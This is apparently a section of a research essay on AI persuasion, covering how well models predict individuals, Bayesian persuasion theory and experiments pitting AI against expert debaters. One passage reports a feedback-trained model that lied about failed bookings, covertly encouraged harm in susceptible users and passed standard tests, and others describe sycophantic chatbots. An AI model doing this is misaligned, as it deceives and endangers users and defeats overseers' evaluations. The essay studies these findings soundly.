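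A more recent test suggests that models still often fall back on the average. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) had models fill in personality questionnaires as particular people would, using either text those people had written or their actual trait scores. In many configurations, the answers stayed close to the population average or to the model's own defaults. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but even it had limited success. Low average error can hide this problem because most people are near the average on most traits. A system that predicts the average for everyone will make small errors for nearly everyone and large errors only for unusual people.

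Short conversations contain some usable information about a person. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel to the office market of Project Deal, employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. An agent then traded for them. Each person also ranked ten books, and the agent's own ranking put 61% of pairs in the same order (about 27 of 45), compared with the 50% expected from guessing (22 or 23). Anthropic called this surprisingly good for such a short chat, which is fair, but that much insight probably wouldn't be enough for a friend to choose a good present.

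A capability gap also depends on how well people do at the same task. In 2015 Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell compared software's personality judgments, based on Facebook likes, with those of the users' friends. The software's ratings had a correlation of 0.56 with the users' self-ratings, compared with 0.49 for the friends' ratings. Spouses did about as well as the software. The software's lead over friends was real, but much smaller than a chess program's lead over a club player.

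### Whether models use what they infer

Simulations are worse at predicting how people change than at predicting what they currently think. Park and colleagues also ran five published psychology experiments on their participants and simulations. The best simulations got the relative sizes of the five effects about right (a correlation of 0.92), but typically made them about five times too large. A persuader that relied on these simulations would know roughly which approaches worked better, but would greatly overestimate how well they worked.

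The game MindGames isolates the added difficulties of planning a conversation. A persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of AI models, the speed of their development and public trust in them, and the target likes some of these and dislikes others. The persuader knows all nine effects. The target doesn't know four of them and initially favours a proposal other than the persuader's. The persuader can win by revealing two particular facts, but loses by revealing everything, because the target then chooses the third proposal.

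In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o1-preview and human players try to persuade a simple program in a game. The program answered questions truthfully, gave no information unless asked and always chose the best proposal based on the facts it had. When players could see the program's information and preferences, o1-preview won 78% of games and humans won 22%. When players had to ask for them, the humans' win rate was 11 percentage points higher than o1-preview's.

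The contrast was wider with a stronger model. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, ran the same test on OpenAI's o3, which won 65% of games when it was shown the target's mental state and only 6% when it wasn't. Human players won 22% and 29% respectively. When the players had to ask about the target's mental state, o3 asked too little and revealed too much, averaging 4.7 enquiries and 5.3 revealed facts per game, compared with 6.1 enquiries and 2.5 facts for people.

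The results were less reassuring when Moore and colleagues had people play the target, with values assigned to them and a bonus for choosing well by those values. When persuaders had to ask what the target knew and valued, o3 won 51% of games and human persuaders won 34%, but with fewer than 50 games on each side, that difference could be due to chance. o3's lead was statistically significant when persuaders could see the target's knowledge and values, and again in a further experiment on people's real beliefs. The model did not need to plan around people's minds in the way the game was meant to require, because people volunteer information and respond to rhetoric that a rational program ignores.

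Moore and colleagues conclude that persuasion can succeed without human-like reasoning about other minds. They also acknowledge that o3 may have failed to persuade the program for more ordinary reasons, such as weak multi-step planning or the program's terse replies. o3 dates from April 2025, and a newer model may well have learned to ask questions.

Negotiation shows a similar failure with the asking taken out. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had AI agents bargain over a car with ten terms, including price, delivery date, colour and warranty. Each agent had private weights for these, and its utility from a contract was the weighted sum

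U = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … ,

where each φ describes one feature of the contract and each θ says how much the agent cares about it. The researchers rescaled the results so that 0 was the point at which an agent would walk away and 1 was its ideal contract. In some negotiations one or both agents received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. Each row below averages over 100 trials.

| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility |
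|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 |

Informed buyers gained almost nothing, while informed sellers made the buyer better off and, if anything, did worse themselves. Yet the agents identified the other side's main priorities early and mostly correctly in their written reasoning. A good negotiator who learns that the buyer badly wants the luxury interior will charge for it. These sellers tended to concede it, and when they gave up their preferred model or interior, they got essentially the same price as when the buyer conceded. The final price depended much more on the first figure anyone mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

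Cosentino and colleagues then required agents to write down what they would give and what they wanted in return before each offer. The agents' reasoning became tidier, but their deals did not improve. When both agents knew each other's priorities, the share of negotiations that collapsed rose from 13% to 20%.

Training that rewards models for being helpful can't be the whole explanation, because the same model played the buyers, who tended to withhold what they thought the seller wanted. The main experiments used Qwen3-235B, with a replication on DeepSeek-R1. Both are open-weight models from 2025, so the result is weak evidence of what the best agents of late 2026 would do. In Project Deal, Anthropic's stronger model did get better prices than its weaker one, but nobody showed that this was because it understood the other side better.

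### How much tailoring adds

Giving a persuader detailed knowledge of a person has so far made only a small difference, less than we would expect if such knowledge were the key to changing her mind. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 language models about political issues. They tried three forms of personalisation. In the simplest, the model saw the person's initial attitude and her explanation of it. For the other two, they trained either the persuader or a second model that selected its replies on such information and nine demographic and political facts.

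On average, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points to the persuasive effect (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no personalisation method added more than 1 point. Telling the model to use facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with a basic instruction to be persuasive.

The usual reading, that fears of "microtargeting" (fitting political messages to small groups or individuals) are overblown, seems right for profiles of this kind. But the 0.43 points measure only what a profile adds, because the models with and without one could both read everything the person typed. Someone who says that she worries about her mother's care home has personalised the conversation herself. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message from the same model. Some of that advantage probably comes from responding to the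 individual, though conversations also leave room for more arguments.

The profiles also contained only nine facts and a paragraph, much less than Park's interviews and far less than an AI companion would learn in a year. The conversations averaged nine minutes, so nobody in the experiment had a relationship with the model. The result therefore doesn't settle the case that worried Beth Barnes most, in which a familiar assistant spends a lot of time with a person.

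Knowing about individuals might help a persuader more in choosing whom to approach than in choosing what to say. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), people reported their belief after every message from an AI persuader. Of 84 people, 44 barely changed their belief, while the other 40 shifted a lot early on and then drifted part of the way back. If half of a population can't be persuaded, a persuader who could identify the other half in advance would get the same total effect from half as many conversations. But the researchers grouped people by how they had responded, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone could have identified the persuadable people beforehand.

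### Limits that more capability may not remove

Some of the errors in these studies occur because people answer inconsistently. Participants in the interview study changed their answers to about one question in five when asked again two weeks later, and no single prediction could have matched both answers.

This consistency figure is often treated as a ceiling, but a good model could beat it. Suppose every question has two options and everyone gives their usual answer with probability *q*, independently each time. Two attempts by the same person agree with probability

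q² + (1 − q)².

If a person's two answers to the same question agree 79.5% of the time, *q*, the chance that she gives her usual answer, is about 0.88. A model that always predicted her usual answer would then be right 88% of the time. That is higher than her agreement with herself because the model's answers wouldn't vary as hers do. The figure is only illustrative, since many of the survey's questions have more than two options and some people are more consistent than others. Still, it suggests that today's simulations could improve a good deal, and that no system, however intelligent, could correctly predict about one answer in eight.

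Missing information also limits how well an AI could model a person, and this limit depends more on access than on intelligence. Anthropic concluded that the trading in its book market went well, and that the market fell short mostly because of what the agents didn't know about people. A more capable system could ask better questions in five minutes, but it couldn't deduce that someone had already read the book. A mediocre model with access to a person's messages, purchases and location might easily predict her behavior better than a far more capable one that had only just begun talking with her.

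Even rich data may not help much in predicting what happens to people over years. In the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results Matthew Salganik and colleagues published in 2020, 160 research teams received almost 13,000 variables about more than 4,000 American families, collected between a child's birth and age nine. The teams tried to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including school grades, eviction and a parent's loss of a job. The best models explained about 20% of the variation in grades and material hardship, and only about 5% in the other four outcomes. They were only slightly more accurate than a simple regression with four predictors.

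The Challenge took place before modern language models, and larger samples or better methods would probably have raised these figures somewhat. But much of what determines whether a family loses its home in six years' time hasn't happened yet. No amount of insight into the family would reveal that a landlord will die or an employer will move to another state.

These limits are good reasons to doubt that AI will ever predict people's lives in detail, but weaker reasons to doubt that it could steer them. Someone trying to influence a purchase needs to know whether their last remark helped, not where the buyer will be living in six years.

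### Steering by feedback

A persuader who can see the effect of each attempt might need only a crude model of the person, because they can adjust the next attempt in response. A thermostat similarly keeps a room at 20 degrees by measuring the temperature and reacting to it, without any model of the weather or the walls.

Simple arithmetic shows how far a poor model can go. Suppose a system drafts 12 replies and a second model guesses which will move the listener most. If the guesses correlate with the true effects at *r*, and the true effects vary across drafts with standard deviation σ, then choosing the top-rated draft beats choosing at random by about

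1.63 × r × σ,

where 1.63 is the expected maximum of 12 draws from a standard normal distribution. With *r* at only 0.20, the same as the correlation for Peng's digital twins, the gain is a third of a standard deviation. The system can also repeat the trick at every turn, although the gains may not add up neatly.

Hackenburg and colleagues built something very like this. They used 56,283 conversations to train a model to predict how much each reply would change a listener's belief, then had it choose from at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This added 2.32 points to the persuasive effect of open-source models, over five times as much as personalisation did on average. It added only 0.63 points for models from the leading companies, perhaps because their candidate replies were too alike to offer much choice (a small σ in the formula). The model that chose the replies had learned how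 people in general respond at each point in a conversation, and it could choose without a profile of the listener.

Training can build the same kind of selection into a system even when no one asks for persuasion. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Each round of training made well-rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely. The model learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, because users rated it badly when it reported the error. In therapy-style conversations, it learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who wanted encouragement.

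The researchers then made most of the therapy users reward good advice and left a minority who rewarded encouragement. Even when the minority was 2% of users, the model learned to identify them from cues in their background and earlier conversation. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else normal advice.

Such a small minority is enough because training pushes a model towards even a tiny extra reward. Suppose good advice earns 1 point from a sensible user and 0 from a susceptible one, and harmful encouragement earns the reverse. If 2% of users are susceptible, giving everyone good advice earns 0.98 points on average, giving everyone encouragement earns 0.02, and telling the two groups apart earns 1. To gain the extra 0.02, the model only has to learn which group a user belongs to. The targeting was also hard to catch, because the model behaved well with 98% of users, and the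 models in these experiments often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Mixing safety examples into the training did little to remove the behaviour. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked better but sometimes left subtler manipulation behind.

The experiment made the model's task easier than it would be in practice. A language model played the users, and the researchers wrote hints of gullibility into the backgrounds of the susceptible ones. A model wouldn't be given such hints about real people, though people reveal a lot in conversation.

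Later work supports the basic mechanism but casts doubt on simulated users. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users complained that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. The company later said that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signals that limited flattery. Nobody showed that the model had singled out vulnerable people, but it had become more flattering to users in general. OpenAI did not catch the problem in its tests before release.

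The doubt about simulated users comes from the belief-tracing study by Moore and colleagues, who found that ordinary language models make poor stand-ins for human listeners. An AI judge rated the simulated conversations 65 out of 100 for human-likeness and real ones 80. The researchers' own simulated listener, which tracked several linked beliefs, scored 81. For the claim that social media make people stupid, for instance, one linked belief might be that short videos damage attention. The simulator split each message into separate arguments, used them to adjust the relevant beliefs, and then wrote a reply. These scores measure whether a conversation looks human, which is much easier than predicting what a particular person will do.

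An AI that practiced persuasion only on a poor stand-in for humans might learn tricks that fail on real people. Companies with hundreds of millions of users don't face this problem because they can learn from those users.

AI systems can learn only from what they can measure. Clicks, purchases and ratings arrive within seconds, so a system can adjust to them thousands of times. A change in someone's political beliefs is harder to observe unless they keep reporting it, as participants in experiments do. Votes are even harder to learn from because people cast them in secret, years apart, and after hearing from many other persuaders. A campaign could train a system on what people say they believe, but the system would learn what makes people say they agree, which may differ from what changes their beliefs.

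## What a better-informed speaker can do to a careful listener

Economists have studied how a speaker can influence a listener who never reasons badly and knows exactly what the speaker wants, whereas much of the worry about persuasive AI concerns listeners who are gullible, tired or emotional. A speaker who controls the evidence can still gain a great deal from the careful listener. No amount of skill can raise that gain above a certain limit, though the limit no longer holds if the listener is wrong about the speaker.

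### The prosecutor and the judge

In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), Kamenica and Gentzkow imagine a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible. The judge thinks convicting an innocent person is as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, for example which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness. The judge knows which investigation he chose and why, and the law requires him to report the result honestly.

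If he doesn't investigate at all, the judge acquits everyone, because any given defendant is probably innocent. If he investigates with perfect accuracy, she convicts the guilty 30%. He does best with an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, but also points to guilt for three in seven of the innocent. For 100 defendants, the results are:

| | Guilty | Innocent | Total |
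|---|---|---|---|
| Report points to guilt | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Report points to innocence | 0 | 40 | 40 |

When the report points to guilt, the defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent, so the judge convicts. (If a tie seems too weak a reason to convict, the prosecutor can design the test to flag 29 innocent people instead of 30.) The judge knows that 70 of the 100 defendants are innocent, but she convicts 60.

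The judge is right about the 30 guilty people she convicts and the 40 innocent people she acquits, or 70% of the time. With no evidence, she would acquit everyone and also be right 70% of the time. So the prosecutor gets all the benefit of the investigation, and the judge, by her own standard, neither gains nor loses. But this doesn't protect the people she decides about, since 30 innocent defendants now go to prison and none would have without the investigation.

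The prosecutor hides nothing from her, so on the definition of manipulation as hidden influence he hasn't manipulated her.

A judge who could commit to a stricter standard would do much better. If she convicted only when guilt was at least 90% likely, the prosecutor could win at most 33 convictions, about 3 of them mistaken, and her verdicts would be correct about 97% of the time. He would have to supply better evidence because he could not win convictions without it.

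### Why 60% is the limit

Suppose the evidence can leave the judge with various beliefs about guilt, μ₁, μ₂ and so on, with probabilities τ₁, τ₂ and so on. If she updates correctly, these must average out to her starting belief μ₀:

τ₁μ₁ + τ₂μ₂ + … = μ₀

In the example, the average probability of guilt she assigns after seeing the evidence is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If she expected the evidence to make her more confident of guilt on average, she should already be more confident.

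Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only restriction. A speaker who is free to design the evidence can produce any spread of beliefs with the right average. This gives a simple formula for a yes-or-no decision. Let *p* be the listener's starting belief and *t* the higher belief at which she says yes. If she says yes with probability *P*, those cases alone contribute at least *P* × *t* to her average belief, which has to equal *p*. So

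P ≤ p / t,

and 0.3/0.5 is 60%.

Other decisions can be analyzed with a graph of the speaker's payoff *v*(μ) for each belief μ the listener might end up with. If a string is stretched tightly over the top of the graph, its height at the listener's starting belief is the most the speaker can get. For the prosecutor, *v* is 0 below 0.5 and 1 from there on, so the string rises in a straight line from a payoff of 0 at belief 0 to a payoff of 1 at belief 0.5. At the judge's starting belief of 0.3, its height is 0.6. If the judge starts at 0.5 or above, she already convicts, so the prosecutor can't gain from any evidence.

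The prosecutor gains only because the verdict is all or nothing. If the judge set a fine in proportion to the probability of guilt, the average fine would be the same no matter what evidence the prosecutor designed. Purchases and votes are more like verdicts than fines of this kind.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that the speaker can't do better under any other rules of communication, as long as the listener still understands the situation. A superintelligent lawyer facing this judge could therefore get no more than 60%. A capability gap might help a speaker find the best investigation, but it wouldn't raise the limit.

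A careful listener can always ignore the speaker's evidence, so on average it can't leave her worse off than no evidence would. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) proves that this holds even for a listener with a certain bias in how she updates her beliefs. It also gives one example in which she is better off if the speaker knows the size of her bias and one in which she is worse off, so a speaker's skill at reading people doesn't always harm them.

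### Misjudging the speaker

Suppose the only change is that the judge mistakes the prosecutor for a neutral investigator whose tests are always accurate. The prosecutor orders a test that points to guilt for every defendant and honestly reports the result. The judge convicts all 100 and is right about 30 of them, whereas before she would have been right about at least 70.

His test is worthless, so in this case he knows no more about the defendants than she does, and the harm comes entirely from her mistake about him.

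She doesn't need to see through every biased prosecutor, though. Suppose she thinks that a prosecutor is neutral with probability *x* and otherwise always reports guilt. After a report of guilt, her belief that the defendant is guilty is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × (1 − x)),

which reaches 50% when *x* is 4/7, or about 57%. If 57% of prosecutors really are neutral, her verdicts are right every time with those and 30% of the time with the rest, which averages to 70%. She has lost nothing. She loses only if biased prosecutors are more common than she thinks. People have a rough idea of how often salespeople and politicians mislead them, but much less basis for a similar estimate about a new AI model.

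In Anthropic's trial with data analysts, anyone who had known about the coin flips would have considered the agent's arguments but ignored its preference for one option.

A listener can also be right about a speaker's aims and wrong about his methods. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) points out that if the prosecutor can only talk, without evidence, a careful judge ignores him and always acquits. He needs evidence that he can't fake, but *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) shows that he doesn't have to promise to report every result. He can run an experiment several times in private and reveal only the best result, and a judge who expects this will respond just as she did before.

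Suppose a test catches every guilty person and wrongly flags 24% of the innocent. If the prosecutor runs it twice and shows the judge the more damning result, it flags about 43% of the innocent, or three in seven, and he gets his 60 convictions. If he runs it ten times while the judge still thinks he ran it twice, about 94% of innocent people get at least one bad result. She then convicts 96 of the 100 defendants and reaches the right verdict on about 34.

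A speaker who has analysed a dataset in many ways can mislead a careful listener by showing her only the results that support his claim, even if every result is real. Medical journals guard against this by requiring researchers to register a trial before they enrol any patients. An AI system that can analyse a dataset a thousand ways in an afternoon makes the problem worse, because its user may assume it tried only three or four.

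Flattering chatbots might seem to show that understanding the speaker gives a listener little protection. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user who reasons perfectly and starts out undecided on a question, such as whether vaccines are safe. In each of 100 rounds, she says which way she leans. The bot then looks at two facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth, and mentions one. An impartial bot picks at random, while a flattering one says whatever best supports her view. The researchers counted how often she became at least 99% sure of the false answer.

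Users who took the bot for impartial were fooled more often the more it flattered them. A bot that flattered in every round and could make things up fooled them half the time. Restricting the bot to true facts made this less common but didn't prevent it. Users who knew the bot might flatter, and judged from its replies how much it did so, were fooled far less often, but they still did worse with a moderately flattering bot than with an impartial one. Selected truths misled these users more than inventions did, probably because selection is harder to detect.

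Chandra and colleagues conclude that warning people isn't enough. That's right if the aim is to make a flattering bot as good as an impartial one, but they didn't compare a flattering bot with no bot, which is the comparison the listener's guarantee covers. If an undecided user's expectations about bots are right on average, the laws of probability limit her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of a falsehood to 1 in 99, however clever the bots are. Even so, 1 in 99 of a billion users would be about 10 million people. A user who wrongly trusts the bot doesn't have this protection.

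### When silence gives a speaker away

A careful listener can learn from what a speaker leaves out. Suppose used cars vary in quality from 0 to 100, with every level equally common, and buyers pay what they expect a car to be worth. Sellers know the quality of their own cars. They can show an inspection report or say nothing, but they can't forge a report.

If buyers assumed that a car without a report was average, they would pay 50 for it, and every seller with a better car would show the report. The cars still without one would then average 25, so sellers with cars worth more than 25 would show theirs too. This continues until only sellers of the very worst cars withhold their reports, and buyers can infer that any car without a report is one of the worst. Economists call this unravelling. It happens without a law forcing disclosure, as long as buyers can trust the reports.

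Small changes stop this process before every seller reports. If a report costs 10, a seller gains from it only when the car's quality minus 10 exceeds the average quality of cars without reports, so sellers of cars below 20 stay silent. If reports are free but half of the buyers naively assume that a car without a report is average, sellers of the worst third of cars stay silent. The naive buyers then pay 50 for cars worth about 17 on average.

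To learn from a seller's silence, a buyer also has to know what the seller could have mentioned. According to *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986), a single self-interested speaker may reveal everything if the listener is strategically sophisticated and well informed about both the relevant variables and the speaker's interests. A buyer who has never heard of rust inspections won't notice that the seller hasn't mentioned one. The more a speaker knows about things the listener has never considered, the less she can infer from what he leaves out.

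A speaker can also disclose everything in a form that few people will work through. *Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2022) describes a laboratory experiment in which senders had to report their information truthfully but could choose how complicated to make the report. Senders made it needlessly complex more than half the time, and they benefited because receivers made systematic mistakes in reading it. The receivers may have been naive about why the report was complex or overconfident about their ability to understand it. AI makes complicated documents easy to write, though it also makes them easier to read for anyone with their own AI system.

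Limited attention doesn't always favour the speaker. Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani (2022), in *Persuasion Through Selective Disclosure*, consider a seller who has room to mention only one of a product's two features. Suppose a skier would rate a resort's snow and nightlife from 0 to 10 each, with every score equally likely. A billboard mentions one of the two at random, while an advertiser who knows the skier's tastes mentions whichever she will like more.

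If the targeted advertisement shows her a feature she rates at 8, a wary skier realises that the other is between 0 and 8. She guesses 4, for a total of 12. An unwary skier guesses 5, the average for any feature, for a total of 13. Over many such advertisements, the unwary skier overrates resorts by about 1.7 points. But the wary skier learns more from the targeted advertisement than from the billboard, because it tells her something about both features. If it shows her a 4, she knows that neither feature rates above 4 and can decide not to go.

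Hoffmann and colleagues prove that wary listeners gain from such targeting under fairly general conditions. Unwary listeners sometimes gain too, for example when rival sellers all look better than they are by similar amounts, so the errors cancel out. At fixed prices, a privacy rule that stopped sellers from learning people's tastes could therefore hurt the people it was meant to protect. The result requires that buyers either know the seller has studied them or have several sellers to compare.

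### Rival speakers

In court, the usual remedy for a biased prosecutor is a defence lawyer. Suppose she can order tests too. When the prosecutor's report leaves the judge 50% sure of guilt, the defence orders an accurate test and wins acquittals for the half who are innocent. When the judge is unsure but leans towards acquittal, the prosecutor gains by ordering an accurate test himself. Neither lawyer can take back what the other has shown, so the testing stops only when the judge knows the whole truth and decides every case correctly.

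Competition between speakers can even reduce how much the listener has to work out for herself. If two speakers want opposite things, almost any fact helps one of them, and that one will mention it. Milgrom and Roberts show that when interests are sufficiently opposed, a listener may need little prior knowledge or scepticism to reach the right decision.

Laboratory experiments provide some support for the theory. Wu and Ye (2021), in *Competition in Persuasion*, found that single senders chose noisy evidence and receivers acted on it, much as Kamenica and Gentzkow predict. Two competing senders revealed more in total than one. More rivals should increase disclosure further, but according to *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020), sellers competing for one customer disclose everything only as the number of sellers approaches infinity.

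Rival speakers help a listener much less when they share an interest. Ten prosecutors are no more useful to a judge than one, and ten car makers whose engines all have the same fault might prefer not to mention it. The same is true of AI models with similar leanings.

The rivals also need roughly equal abilities. If the defence lawyer can't afford the test, or doesn't know it exists, the judge is back to being right 70% of the time. An AI guardian facing a much stronger persuader would have the same problem. Researchers have begun to test AI advisers in this role.

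Competition works less well when both sides know the facts and argue about what they mean. Suppose an investment fund made money in three of the past five years. If each year's result was a coin toss, the chance of that exact sequence was 1 in 32. A salesman who has studied the record can find a story about interest rates that makes the same sequence certain. A listener who prefers whichever story fits the data best will choose the salesman's, even if the results were luck.

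A rival won't necessarily correct this. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021), in *Using Models to Persuade*, find that competing persuaders push one another towards stories that fit the data better and better. If a story explains the fund's record perfectly whether or not the fund is any good, it teaches the listener nothing about the fund. Competition therefore tends to keep listeners from learning from the data. They also find that a persuader with several listeners does better with private messages tailored to each. A chatbot's conversations are private by default, which also keeps rivals from seeing and answering its arguments.

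### What the models leave out

The judge has only two possibilities to consider, guilt and innocence, and she knows both. But in *Bayesian persuasion*, a forum post that applies the model to persuasive AI, Tadepalli expects that defining all the possible states of the world would be practically impossible in most cases. A speaker much more capable than the listener could think of possibilities that she can't, and choose which ones to tell her about.

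*Causal Persuasion* (Burkovskaya and Starkov, 2026) shows how far a better-informed speaker can mislead an otherwise careful listener. People with an MBA earn more. Suppose that the degree itself has no effect on pay, and that ability and social skills lead people both to take one and to earn more. A business school wants an employee to believe that the degree raises pay. The employee suspects instead that earning more leads people to take the degree.

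The school tells her about another variable, work experience, which also raises pay. She looks at accurate data and finds that experience and MBAs are unrelated in the population as a whole, but that among people on the same salary, those with less experience are more likely to have an MBA. If high pay led people to take MBAs, experience would too, by raising their pay, so experience and MBAs would be related in the whole population. The only explanation using these three variables is that the degree and experience each raise pay, so she believes the school.

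Her employer now wants to correct her. Telling her about ability isn't enough, because social skills also affect both who gets an MBA and how much they earn, so MBAs and pay remain related among people of equal ability. He has to name every common cause, and there could be dozens, whereas the school needed only one variable to mislead her. The school at least couldn't have convinced her that a true causal link runs in the opposite direction. But it is often easier to convince someone that one thing causes another than that it doesn't, whether or not the claim is true.

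The employee would be safer if she allowed for causes she hadn't thought of, as most sensible people do. But someone who always allowed for them could never learn from an expert that one thing causes another, except perhaps through an experiment. So the employee would have to decide how much to trust the school, and she could misjudge it as the judge misjudged the prosecutor.

The models also assume that the listener can work out what any piece of evidence implies, instantly and without effort. Real listeners get tired and make predictable mistakes, and economists have separate models of platforms that learn when users are likely to make these mistakes.

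Finally, the standard model holds the listener's wants fixed. Kamenica's (2019) review of the field distinguishes persuasion by information from changing people's incentives and from making an action easier, and the prosecutor may use only information. Linch counts much more as persuasion, including attempts to change people's preferences, emotions and sense of who they are. An AI companion might do this over a year of daily conversation. It would then be hard even to state the guarantee that a careful listener can't lose. If a companion gradually persuaded someone to care less about her friends and more about talking to it, she might be worse off by her original standards but better off by her new ones.

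## How far AI persuasion exceeds human persuasion

In economic theory, a speaker can gain only so much from a listener who weighs all the evidence correctly. Real listeners make mistakes, so only experiments can show how persuasive an AI system is, and how much more persuasive than a skilled person. In text conversations, the best recent systems have been more persuasive than world championship debaters and professional fundraisers by a clear margin. They seem to do this mainly by writing more and faster, and it isn't clear how much more persuasive that can make them.

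### AI against expert humans

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports four preregistered experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues ran between October 2025 and May 2026, with support from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

In the first three experiments, participants chatted by text with a partner who argued for one of ten British policy proposals. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether the partner was a person or an AI. Participants rated their agreement with the proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, all instructed to rely on facts and evidence.

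The first experiment compared these models with random laypeople, laypeople who had won a four-round persuasion tournament, and world championship debaters. The experts could choose their issues and research them beforehand, had practised on real participants, and competed for £1,000 bonuses.

In the paper's first version, from June 2026, the AI led random laypeople by 8.2 points, tournament winners by 5.6 and champion debaters by 4.6. In the November revision, its lead over the debaters is 6.0 points. Even on the smaller figure, the AI's lead over the debaters was larger than the debaters' lead over random laypeople, which was 3.6 points (8.2 − 4.6).

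Skill made little difference among the humans. The AI moved agreement by 13.9 points on average compared with the control group, so a typical debater managed about 8. Within each group, the standard deviation between persuaders was only about 0.7 points. Hackenburg and colleagues could not detect any differences among the debaters, so they used the figure for all groups as a cautious substitute. A debater three standard deviations above average would therefore have reached about 10 points, still well short of the AI.

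Debating contests may reward the wrong skills, since debaters usually have to impress judges rather than change a stranger's mind. The comparison group in the third experiment was therefore 19 professional canvassers, who had held a median of about 10,000 persuasive conversations with strangers in their careers. The AI moved people 5.9 points further than the canvassers did (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 7.5).

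In an older contest, AI and human debaters performed about equally well. *This House Debates AI* describes 100 Oxford-style debates between Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, and 20 experienced human debaters. Independent raters judged the model the winner 51.2% of the time, an Elo lead of only about 8 points. But the raters were judging who debated better, which can differ from who changed more minds.

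### Where the lead comes from

For the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave elite debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own results, and see what the AI would have written at key moments. The experiment also included an AI that had to write at the debaters' speed and length.

Slowing the AI down was easy, but the models were bad at keeping to a word limit. The researchers therefore reset each model's target every day:

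next target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average message length (51 words), M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the conversations already collected. If a model had averaged 60 words after 40% of its conversations, its next target would be (51 − 0.4 × 60)/0.6, or 45 words. Averaging 45 words in the remaining conversations would bring its overall average to 51.

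| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before a message | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 |
| AI at human speed and length | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 second | 0 |

Coaching helped the debaters a little, and the restricted AI only tied with them. The restriction cut the AI's checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. On 100-point scales, participants rated the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned about 12 points lower. Their ratings of how well it understood them fell by about half as much.

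The number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two experiments. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no significant difference between AI and humans. It's less clear why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a particular listener cares about. People might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the claims themselves.

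At human speed, the AI argued about as well as a coached champion. If it had understood its listeners much better than the debaters did, it should have kept some of its lead. This isn't conclusive, because the AI was still told to win with facts, and a 55-word limit hurts that strategy more than most. An AI told to ask questions and then pick its one best argument might have done better. But human persuaders who relied mostly on stories, values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts, so the data don't suggest that reading people well would have helped in this format.

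In the capability-gap argument, an AI's power to steer people comes from understanding them. These results suggest that a system can get some of that power from volume alone, even if it understands people no better than an expert does.

The AI's lead may also depend on the debates being typed. A debater who wrote 54 words every 95 seconds produced about 34 words a minute, whereas people speak at around 150. An AI system can't speak much faster than that and still be understood, so it would lose most of its speed advantage in a spoken conversation, though it would still have more facts available than nearly any human. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test speech. Their rules also slowed the human debaters by barring them from pasting in prepared text or typing while waiting for a reply.

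### What makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion*, the 2025 study that found little benefit from tailoring, also tested what makes a model persuasive. To isolate the effect of size, Hackenburg and colleagues gave open-source models of very different sizes the same training in conversation. Among these models, each tenfold increase in the computing power used for initial training added about 1.8 points to the persuasive effect. Across all the models in the study, the increase was 1.6 points.

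Post-training, which developers apply after that initial stage, could matter more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, released seven months apart and about equal in size, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers expect a hundredfold increase in computing power to add 3.2 points.

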